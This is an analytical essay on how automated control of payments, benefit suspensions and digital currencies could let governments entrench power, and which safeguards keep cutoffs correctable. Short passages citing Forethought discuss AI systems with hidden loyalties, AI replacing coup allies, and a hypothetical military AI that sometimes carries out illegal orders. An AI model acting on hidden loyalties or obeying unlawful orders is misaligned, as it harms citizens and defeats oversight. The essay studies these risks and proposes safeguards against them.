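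The people who enforce orders physically are much harder to replace with machines. A family with no money for rent stays in its flat until somebody evicts it, and somebody has to break up a street market where people trade without bank accounts. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios needed AI far more capable than what existed then. AI has improved greatly since, but no government has handed its policing to machines. Cost may not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1.

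AI systems might also refuse to carry out an unlawful freeze. Forethought does not expect them to be "slavishly loyal" by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. Whether they would refuse depends on who trains them and who can change them afterwards. Every copy of a model could respond the same way, so relying on AI could be better than relying on a frightened clerk, or much worse.

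Software can also fail, and opponents can attack it. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, another online essay, argues that robot soldiers may follow orders that humans would balk at, but that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. In June 2025 hackers disrupted Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank that serves the armed forces. If a ruler puts all payments through one system, an attack on it could also stop his police from being paid.

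### What people can do without official money

Losing access to money can stop someone from buying food, paying rent or hiring a lawyer, and a protest movement also needs money for transport and printing. Canada's freezes and the sanctions on judges in The Hague show that governments can quickly cut off some of this access. But most Canadian protesters regained access to their accounts within days, and the judges kept their jobs.

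A government could also do this without making any false accusations. DWP staff found a mistake, sometimes of only a few pence, in 24% of randomly sampled Universal Credit claims. Suppose 1,000 of a government's critics receive the benefit and make mistakes at the same rate. An agency that used AI to examine all their claims closely would find errors in about 240, and could suspend those payments while it investigated. The abuse would be in choosing whom to examine, and a court that reviewed one case at a time would probably miss it.

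The strongest objection to the idea that automated control of money could become hard to reverse is that people find other ways to pay. North Korea is one of the hardest historical tests of this objection. In November 2009, its government replaced the currency and capped how much old money each household could exchange, which wiped out many traders' savings. It also restricted the private markets that people had relied on for food since the famine of the 1990s. Prices soared, and within a few months the government let the markets operate again. The government stayed in power, though, so an informal economy can keep people fed without threatening the regime.

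Cash is also less independent of governments than it looks. On 8 November 2016, India cancelled banknotes that made up 86% of its cash by value, with a few hours' notice. This caused enormous disruption but failed to catch the people holding untaxed cash. Officials had expected much of that cash never to come back, but over 99% of the cancelled notes reached the banks, partly because people found others to deposit money for them.

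Rival firms can help too. During the 1955-56 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents ran a car pool to avoid the segregated buses. Insurers cancelled the policies on its vehicles, which could have ended the car pool. An insurance agent in Atlanta then found cover at Lloyd's of London, which had no reason to fear Montgomery's officials.

Alabama also convicted Martin Luther King under an old law against boycotts, but the boycott went on. In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Kolt warns that perfect enforcement by AI could end resistance to unjust laws and so hinder legal reform. The Montgomery boycotters, for example, could keep breaking a law long enough to win because the authorities could not stop every shared car. A payment system that blocked their petrol purchases might have stopped those cars.

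### Appeals inside the same system

On 13 November 1956, a state court banned the car pool run by Montgomery's bus boycotters. The same day, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that segregation on the city's buses was unconstitutional. The boycotters won because they could reach a court that the city and the state did not control.

People who lose access to money sometimes have to appeal through the system that cut them off. Bank of America's customers in California had to prove their identity to an agency that hardly ever answered its phone, and South Africans who had been refused a grant by software could appeal only online. A government can also control access to lawyers. British sanctions law lets people with frozen assets pay reasonable legal fees, but they need a licence from the Treasury, which also administers the freeze. The Treasury does issue these licences, but a government that wanted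 to obstruct appeals could delay them.

AI could help someone without a lawyer write a good appeal in an hour. But an agency could also use AI to answer each appeal within a minute, and people would still have no human official to persuade.

Independent courts are a strong objection to the premise that automated control of money could become hard to reverse. Courts stopped Bank of America's filter, blocked the cuts in Idaho and ruled against Canada's freezes. But all three cases arose in democracies where governments and banks mostly obey judges. The Canadian courts also ruled long after the accounts had reopened, too late to help anyone who needed money during the freeze. The premise is therefore weak for a country with independent judges and much stronger for one where the ruler appoints and dismisses them.

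### Dependence among the people in charge

Officials who rely on a system can lose the ability to work without it, or even to notice its mistakes. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares language models to the *piaoni* system of Ming China, in which secretaries drafted replies for the emperor to approve. Whoever writes the draft frames the choice, and a busy ruler tends to approve the draft. A minister who receives 400 proposed account freezes, each with a summary, is in much the same position.

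The paper's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The example also shows a limit to the argument, because the airline's lawyers had a reason to check the citations, and the error came out when they could not find the cases. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* raises a similar concern about officials who rely uncritically on AI they cannot inspect. Both works are mainly arguments about what could happen, and offer little evidence of how often officials lose control this way.

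Australia's benefit penalty software is the best counterexample to lock-in. The government was able to take it offline in 2026 because people kept their benefits in the meantime. Switching off the only system that pays pensions would be far harder. People's dependence on payments therefore makes the payment system as a whole much harder to switch off than any one penalty inside it.

Rulers also rely on allies, who may fear the system themselves. After Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues arrested and later executed Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, partly because they feared he would use it against them. Forethought points out that AI could replace even the people who had supported a coup. Allies who understood this would have good reason to object before the ruler could do without them. But each might wait for someone else to object first, and doing so is more dangerous when the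 ruler can freeze any minister's account.

### How long such a government could last

Dictatorships have lasted for decades without AI. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the Soviet regime lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991 (80,000 Hours incorrectly gives 79). A country could therefore end up with a government that can't be removed even if it never automated payments. AI control of money would be one more tool for such a government, and perhaps not the most important one.

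80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to war, internal resistance and the deaths of dictators. Control of money would mainly help a regime suppress resistance. It can't stop a foreign army or settle who inherits power. A government that its citizens can't remove would have to solve all three problems to last indefinitely, which is why so much of the work on permanent lock-in is about military dominance and AI that could keep running after its owner dies.

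A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have even odds of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk would have to be below 0.07%. The fact that some dictatorships have survived for 70 years is therefore very weak evidence that one could last forever.

80,000 Hours estimates that the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century is below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The calculation assumes that a dictator would have a 5% chance of succeeding if the technology made it possible and he tried. The total stays below 1% only if the chance that stable totalitarianism becomes possible and someone tries is under 20%. These figures are judgments, and the result is very sensitive to them. If the chance of success were 20%, the total could be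 as high as 4%.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom 80,000 Hours cites, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least that long. His figure covers a much longer period and requires a world government, so it doesn't contradict the lower one. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk from control of money.

### Digital currencies and conditions on spending

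A central bank digital currency is electronic money that a central bank issues to the public, as it does banknotes. Critics fear that a government could decide what people may buy with it. The design determines whether that is possible. The table compares four features with the plans for a digital euro.

| Feature | Who could block or limit a payment | Plans for the digital euro |
|---|---|---|
| Payments between accounts | Whoever runs the accounts or can give them orders | Yes, for online payments |
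| Money stored on a device | Nobody at the moment of payment, though a rule can cap the amount stored | Yes, for offline payments |
| Programmable money, in which the units carry rules such as an expiry date | Whoever writes the rules | Banned in the European Commission's proposal |
| Conditional payments, such as paying when a parcel arrives | The payer and the payee, by agreement | Allowed |

China has already tested digital money with limits on how it can be spent. In October 2020, the city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 people 200 yuan each in digital currency, which they had to spend within about a week at selected shops. The money was a gift to encourage spending, so nobody lost money they already had. But the same limits could be applied to wages or benefits.

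Governments can set such conditions without a digital currency. American food-aid cards don't work for alcohol. From 2016, Australia put 80% of some people's benefits on a cashless debit card that they could not use for alcohol, gambling or cash withdrawals.

The EU has not yet passed a law on the digital euro. Under the Commission's 2023 proposal, the digital euro "shall not be programmable money". In June 2026, the European Parliament's economic committee voted 43 to 14 for its own version, which includes privacy safeguards and offline payments, according to the European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026). The plan would also limit how much each person can hold, with the Commission setting the limit on the European Central Bank's advice, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*. The limit is meant to keep deposits in banks, but because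 people would have to keep most of their savings elsewhere, blocking this one account could not cut them off from all their money.

Talks on the digital euro in November ended without a deal. One unsettled question was access for people under sanctions, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026). A pilot with central bank staff and 36 payment providers should start in the second half of 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The public could get the currency in 2029 if the law passes.

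Other countries have made weaker commitments. In January 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies not to create a digital dollar, but a later president could withdraw the order. In January 2024 the British Treasury and the Bank of England promised not to program a digital pound, and not to launch one without an Act of Parliament. The digital pound did not exist when they made this promise, and a future Parliament could pass a different law.

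A ban on programmable money would prevent only one kind of control. It would stop a government from issuing euros that expire or cannot buy train tickets, but the government could still block a whole account, as Canada did through ordinary banks.

A digital euro could even make some people harder to cut off. One of its aims is to make the euro zone less reliant on American credit cards, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026). That might help a French judge sanctioned by the United States, as long as the European bank that provides his digital euros doesn't apply the American list anyway. The legislation comes with rules on cash as legal tender, EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026) reports. The danger would be much greater if a digital currency replaced cash and bank accounts than if it became a third way to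 pay.

### Conditions that can be observed

If the argument is right, control of money becomes dangerous when five conditions hold at the same time. Outsiders can check each condition without knowing what a ruler intends.

| Condition | What to check | Nearest documented case | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | Whether one organisation's decision blocks wages, benefits and savings together | The US death file | Not every payment depended on it |
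| No payment outside it | Whether people can still use cash, other banks or foreign firms | Sanctions on judges in The Hague | The judges could still use cash and some bank services |
| No independent appeal | Whether anyone outside the gatekeeper can restore access, and how quickly | Canada's emergency order | Courts could still rule on it, though only later |
| No staff able to refuse | Whether an order can take effect without anyone who could stop it | False death records at Social Security | Some staff did refuse, but others complied |
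| No election or court able to switch it off | Whether voters or judges have ever ended such a system | China's debtor list | Nothing, if the party wants to keep it |

Automated control of money can become hard to reverse even when there are many gatekeepers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found that fragmented systems can become entrenched too, because responsibility is spread among so many parties that nobody has to answer for the result. Also, if 20 banks all rely on the same list, a customer choosing among them has only one gatekeeper in practice.

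Entrenchment isn't inevitable. The study's sample includes Amsterdam's Smart Check, which the city dropped after a pilot. The researchers chose only systems for which they could find public documents, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

No documented case meets all five conditions. China probably comes closest, because its voters can't remove the government and its courts answer to the ruling party. But people there can still use cash, and the central bank fines businesses that refuse it. If China stopped protecting cash, that would be a more worrying sign than another blacklist.

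The last condition probably matters most, because a new government or an independent court can restore the others. Australia's Labor Party promised to abolish the cashless debit card, won the May 2022 election and ended the card in March 2023. Some people in the Northern Territory and elsewhere still had to stay on compulsory income management, with a different card.

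## Which safeguards keep cutoffs correctable?

Australian voters got rid of the cashless debit card, but an election is a slow remedy for someone who can't pay this month's rent. Other safeguards can apply sooner, either before a system starts, when it stops someone's money, or once a fault is found. Researchers have also proposed safeguards to stop a government from making its control of money permanent. Almost any of these can become a formality, for example when an official signs a form that nobody has read.

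### Before launch

To learn whether a procedure caused the results of a pilot, an agency needs a comparison group chosen at random. HMRC's pilot of its travel-data check used a random sample of claimants but had no comparison group, because HMRC suspended payments to everyone it investigated. In an internal report, HMRC defended suspending payments first partly as a way of "prompting customers to contact us", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

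HMRC could have tested whether suspending payments made families more likely to reply by suspending them for a random half of the flagged families and only writing to the rest. If 80% of the first half and 78% of the second replied (invented figures), suspension would have made little difference to the reply rate. If the test let 500 families keep their payments for an extra month and 300 of them were ineligible, it would have cost about £35,000 in payments to ineligible families, at the rate for one child. In late October 2025 HMRC did open about 370 enquiries without suspending payments, but it also checked those families' payroll records and sent them a shorter letter, so the results can't isolate the effect of suspension.

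A trial is a weak safeguard if the agency then launches something different. UK law required HMRC to run a pilot, and a cross-government board reviewed the results before recommending a wider rollout. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had by then decided to move the payroll check, but regarded this as an internal matter and did not tell the board. The board now asks agencies once a year whether they have changed anything. That would probably have been too late for the child benefit rollout, which HMRC started and halted within three months.

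Published error rates would let outsiders see a problem early, if the agency measures the right thing. HMRC counted ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no target for how it treated claimants. It looked at complaints only for child benefit as a whole, and these did not rise. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) criticises DEWR for giving the organisations that report job seekers' failures "moderate" ratings on criteria for which it had too little data. The Ombudsman wants DEWR to publish "not assessed" instead.

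Someone also has to be accountable for the system. HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official was responsible for the rollout, and staff at the workshop that moved the payroll check had felt free to make that decision themselves. Under DWP's code of practice, a senior civil servant must approve each notice sent to a bank for the new checks of bank data, with a written assessment of whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. But this approval covers only the request for data, not the suspensions that may follow.

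Independent review of the measure has the same gap. The bill provided for a review every 12 months, according to the ICO's *Eligibility verification measure in the Public Authorities Bill*, a response from the UK's data protection regulator. Sullivan writes that the reviewer will assess how well the measure prevents incorrect payments, but not DWP's ordinary practice for suspending payments. The reviewer could therefore praise a measure that leads to many long and wrongful suspensions. DWP also won't publish the criteria for its flags.

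### At the cutoff

HMRC now gives families a month to reply before it suspends child benefit. In Australia, job seekers' payments are suspended automatically if they miss a requirement while in the penalty zone. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends warning them beforehand, ideally with five days' notice. He found that these automatic suspensions make it harder for people to challenge the penalty itself.

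A warning can help people only if they receive it. DWP's most demanding rules on reaching people apply to its power to take benefit debts from bank accounts without a court order. That power took effect in June 2026, according to New Law Journal's *New debt enforcement powers introduced* (2026). Under the DWP code for that power, enforcement staff must make at least four attempts to reach the debtor, including at least two written notices. If the letters went to an old address, DWP will normally pause and start again.

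#### Holding one sum and protecting living costs

The code also shows how to hold less than a whole account. Suppose a man owes DWP £800 and has £3,000 in the bank. DWP can tell the bank to set aside the £800, leaving him £2,200 to spend. He then has a month to object, and another month to ask for a review once DWP makes the order. DWP loses little by hearing him out, because he can't move the £800 in the meantime, but he could still be in trouble if he needed it for rent. The US order against Wells Fargo applied the same idea of a partial hold to suspect deposits.

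DWP must read at least three months of the debtor's bank statements and may not take money if doing so would leave the household unable to afford essentials such as food and housing. It excludes some income, such as child maintenance, from the calculation. But DWP may miss this income if a statement does not make its source clear, and the debtor then has to point it out.

Software can protect a minimum balance without the customer having to ask. Since 2011, a US rule has required banks that receive a garnishment order (an order to hand over a debtor's money) to leave the customer an amount equal to the federal benefits paid into the account over the previous two months, or the whole balance if that is smaller. The rule covers most kinds of garnishment order, but not a freeze that the bank itself imposes because it suspects fraud.

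While the British bill was before Parliament, Child Poverty Action Group (2025) objected that deductions without a court order lacked sufficient safeguards. The code partly addresses this by letting debtors appeal to a tribunal. But DWP makes the first decision about what they can afford, and deductions can continue during an appeal unless DWP or the tribunal suspends them. These protections also cover people who no longer receive DWP benefits, while someone still on Universal Credit, who probably has less to live on, can lose her whole payment through a suspension she can't appeal.

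#### Starting slowly

Limiting the number of cutoffs per week reduces the harm from faults nobody foresaw. Suppose 40% of a system's cutoffs are wrong and the agency takes six weeks to find out. By then, it will have wrongly cut off 240 people if the limit is 100 cutoffs a week, or 12,000 if the limit is 5,000.

A small random sample of cases is enough to reveal a high error rate. If an agency resolves 100 randomly chosen cases and finds 40 errors, the true error rate is probably between 30% and 50%. Rare faults are harder to catch this way. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 55% chance of not appearing in the first 600 cases.

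Starting slowly also costs money. In the example, the agency stops 17,640 ineligible claims six weeks later than it otherwise would. At £27.05 a week, the child benefit rate for one child, the delay costs about £2.9 million. If the agency uses the six weeks to fix the fault, it spares up to 11,760 entitled families a wrongful suspension, at a cost of about £243 each. The limit is worth having if a wrongful suspension does more than £243 of harm, including the staff time to sort it out. The agency might also recover some of the £2.9 million later.

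HMRC started slowly in 2025, but it didn't use the time to check its results. It opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then sped up in mid-September, eventually reaching a peak of 5,240 a week. There was an early sign of the problem in the third week, when HMRC handled one call for every ten open enquiries (10%). The ratio fell to 4% when HMRC scaled up, probably because many of the new families had not yet noticed or called, and reached 13% by the end of September. HMRC opened about 9,800 enquiries, roughly 40% of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October, just as the problem was becoming clear.

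So a limit on cases does little unless someone has to examine finished cases before raising the limit. For the second rollout, HMRC began with 50 enquiries a week and then 100, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. But HMRC again expanded before most of the results were in. By late July 2026, it had opened more than twice as many enquiries as those rates would have produced and had closed only about a sixth of them.

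### After the cutoff

Continuing payments during an appeal helps only people who appeal, and most don't. To help the rest, an agency has to find everyone affected by a fault and correct their cases without waiting for complaints.

HMRC did this in autumn 2025 for the 5,327 families that its belated payroll check cleared. It told Parliament that it had also apologised to eligible customers. Because HMRC corrected so many cases quickly, some ineligible families probably kept their benefit.

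Australia was more grudging in correcting its unlawful cancellation of 964 people's payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's media release *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) had called on agencies to correct automation errors proactively and quickly. DEWR did review all 964 cases itself, and by December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people. But anyone seeking more had to find old records to prove a loss that the government had caused. Of the 313 people for whom DEWR had recommended no compensation, 54 had sent further information.

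Some of the others may have had nothing to claim, but many were badly placed to make a claim. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of the group, compared with 16% of those using the employment service.

The Australian government took a third approach to income apportionment, an older method that divided people's reported pay across fortnights to calculate their benefits. Parliament retroactively validated the resulting debts, although the method had been inconsistent with the law at the time. People with affected debts from September 2003 to December 2020 can get up to A$600 if they apply by 29 January 2027, according to Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment*. Anyone who accepts gives up the right to sue over how the agency calculated their income for those debts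 (Services Australia, 2026).

The government wanted to avoid the great expense of recalculating potentially millions of debts, according to Austaxpolicy's *Australian Government to Waive 1.2 Million Welfare Debts*. According to a statement published by the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, the method often changed a debt only slightly, and up to a third of those affected ended up owing less. These are good reasons not to recalculate every debt, but weaker reasons to make people apply, because the government could have paid a small fixed sum to everyone with an affected debt. That would have cost more, partly because many people will never apply.

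### Against lasting control

The safeguards so far depend on an agency that will correct the mistakes it finds. A government that wants to keep control permanently might ignore or abolish those safeguards, so the remaining ones have to make it harder to keep control.

An expiry date ends a power unless somebody acts to renew it. Under Canada's Emergencies Act, a public order emergency like the one in 2022 lapses after 30 days unless the government extends it. But renewal can become routine, as it has in the United States. National emergencies, the legal basis for most US asset freezes, lapse after a year unless renewed, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Britain's review of its bank-data checks is an even weaker safeguard, because the power continues whatever the reviewer finds.

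A program's ability to stop payments could also expire on a set date unless the agency had published a current error rate. Payments would then have to continue, as they did when Australia took its penalty system offline. But an agency could miss the date by accident and leave real fraud unchecked.

Forethought proposes that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps with payments depends on whether all the systems must agree to a freeze and whether their failures are independent. Suppose each of three systems has a 10% chance of carrying out an unlawful freeze. If their failures are independent and all three must agree, the chance that the freeze goes through is 0.1%. If any one of them can act alone, the chance is about 27%. If all three suppliers built on the same model, the systems may fail together, and the chance may stay close to 10% even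 when all three must agree.

Having several payment channels also helps, because a person cut off from one can use another. Cash is the most independent of them, and some countries have begun to protect it by law. In April 2025, Hungary amended its constitution to include a right to pay in cash. Since January 2026, larger Australian supermarkets and petrol stations have had to accept cash for most purchases of up to A$500. But a right to spend cash does not help someone whose wages or benefits are stuck in a frozen account, so she also needs an employer or benefits office that can pay her some other way.

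An agency can correct its software only if it can switch it off, so it needs staff who can keep payments going without it. They could not recalculate every claim by hand quickly enough, since 1,000 staff handling 40 cases a day each would need five weeks for a million claims. A more realistic fallback is to repeat everyone's last payment and have staff deal with new claims and urgent changes. This would overpay some people, and it would work only if the agency practised it before an emergency.

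#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Forethought also wants developers to build AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. Developers would write these rules into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and governments would require the same rules in contracts. Independent teams would try to make the model break the rules. Auditors would examine the model, its training data and its training code for hidden loyalties.

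In a payment system, such an AI might have refused to record 6,231 living immigrants as dead because there was no evidence of their deaths, and reported the order to an inspector. Its behavior would depend heavily on how its instructions were worded. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train a military system to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so it sometimes carries out illegal orders.

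This safeguard has limits. Canadian judges took almost two years to rule against the account freezes, so an AI asked to judge the emergency order when it was issued might reasonably have complied. It would also have to accept a law like Australia's that makes an unlawful calculation valid afterwards. And it would sometimes refuse a lawful and urgent freeze, so officials would need a quick way to get a judge's ruling. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that some, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, are hard for one person to remove. The argument is about future systems, and Forethought offers no test of it in a payment system.

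### Whether safeguards let fraud continue

The main objection is that every delay gives fraudsters more money. The sums are large. DWP puts benefit overpayments at about £45 billion over the roughly five years since the pandemic, though this includes honest mistakes. But the safeguards differ greatly in how much delay they cause:

| Safeguard | Delay in stopping real fraud | Who has to act for it to work |
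|---|---|---|
| Trial with a comparison group | Weeks or months, once | The agency |
| Published error rates and a named official | Little or none | The agency |
| Limit on cases per week | Weeks, at the start | The agency |
| Warning before suspension | Up to about a month per case | The person, who has to reply |
| Hold on one sum | None for that sum | The agency or bank |
| Protected minimum | Slower repayment | The bank if automatic, otherwise often the person |
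| Correction for everyone affected | None | The agency |

Several of these safeguards hardly slow an agency down, so the objection about delay is no reason to omit them. They also tend to work without any effort from the person affected, which makes them more useful to someone who is ill or has moved house.

Warning families before stopping their payments can be cheap. A month's notice costs HMRC about £117 for an ineligible family with one child, less than 2% of the roughly £6,300 it expects to save by ending the average ineligible claim. HMRC usually knows who the family is and can try to reclaim the £117. It can still suspend payments if nobody replies, which keeps most of the pressure to respond without penalising families who do.

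The trade-off is sharp when the money moves quickly and nobody knows who has it. If a criminal gang claims unemployment benefit under stolen names, a month's warning may let it collect four more payments that the state will never recover. A bank that sees a stolen deposit leaving an account has minutes to act. In such cases it makes sense to hold the suspect money first and check the person's identity within days. An honest claimant whose money is held still needs something to live on during the check. A protected minimum would provide that, though the state would lose a little money to the gang.
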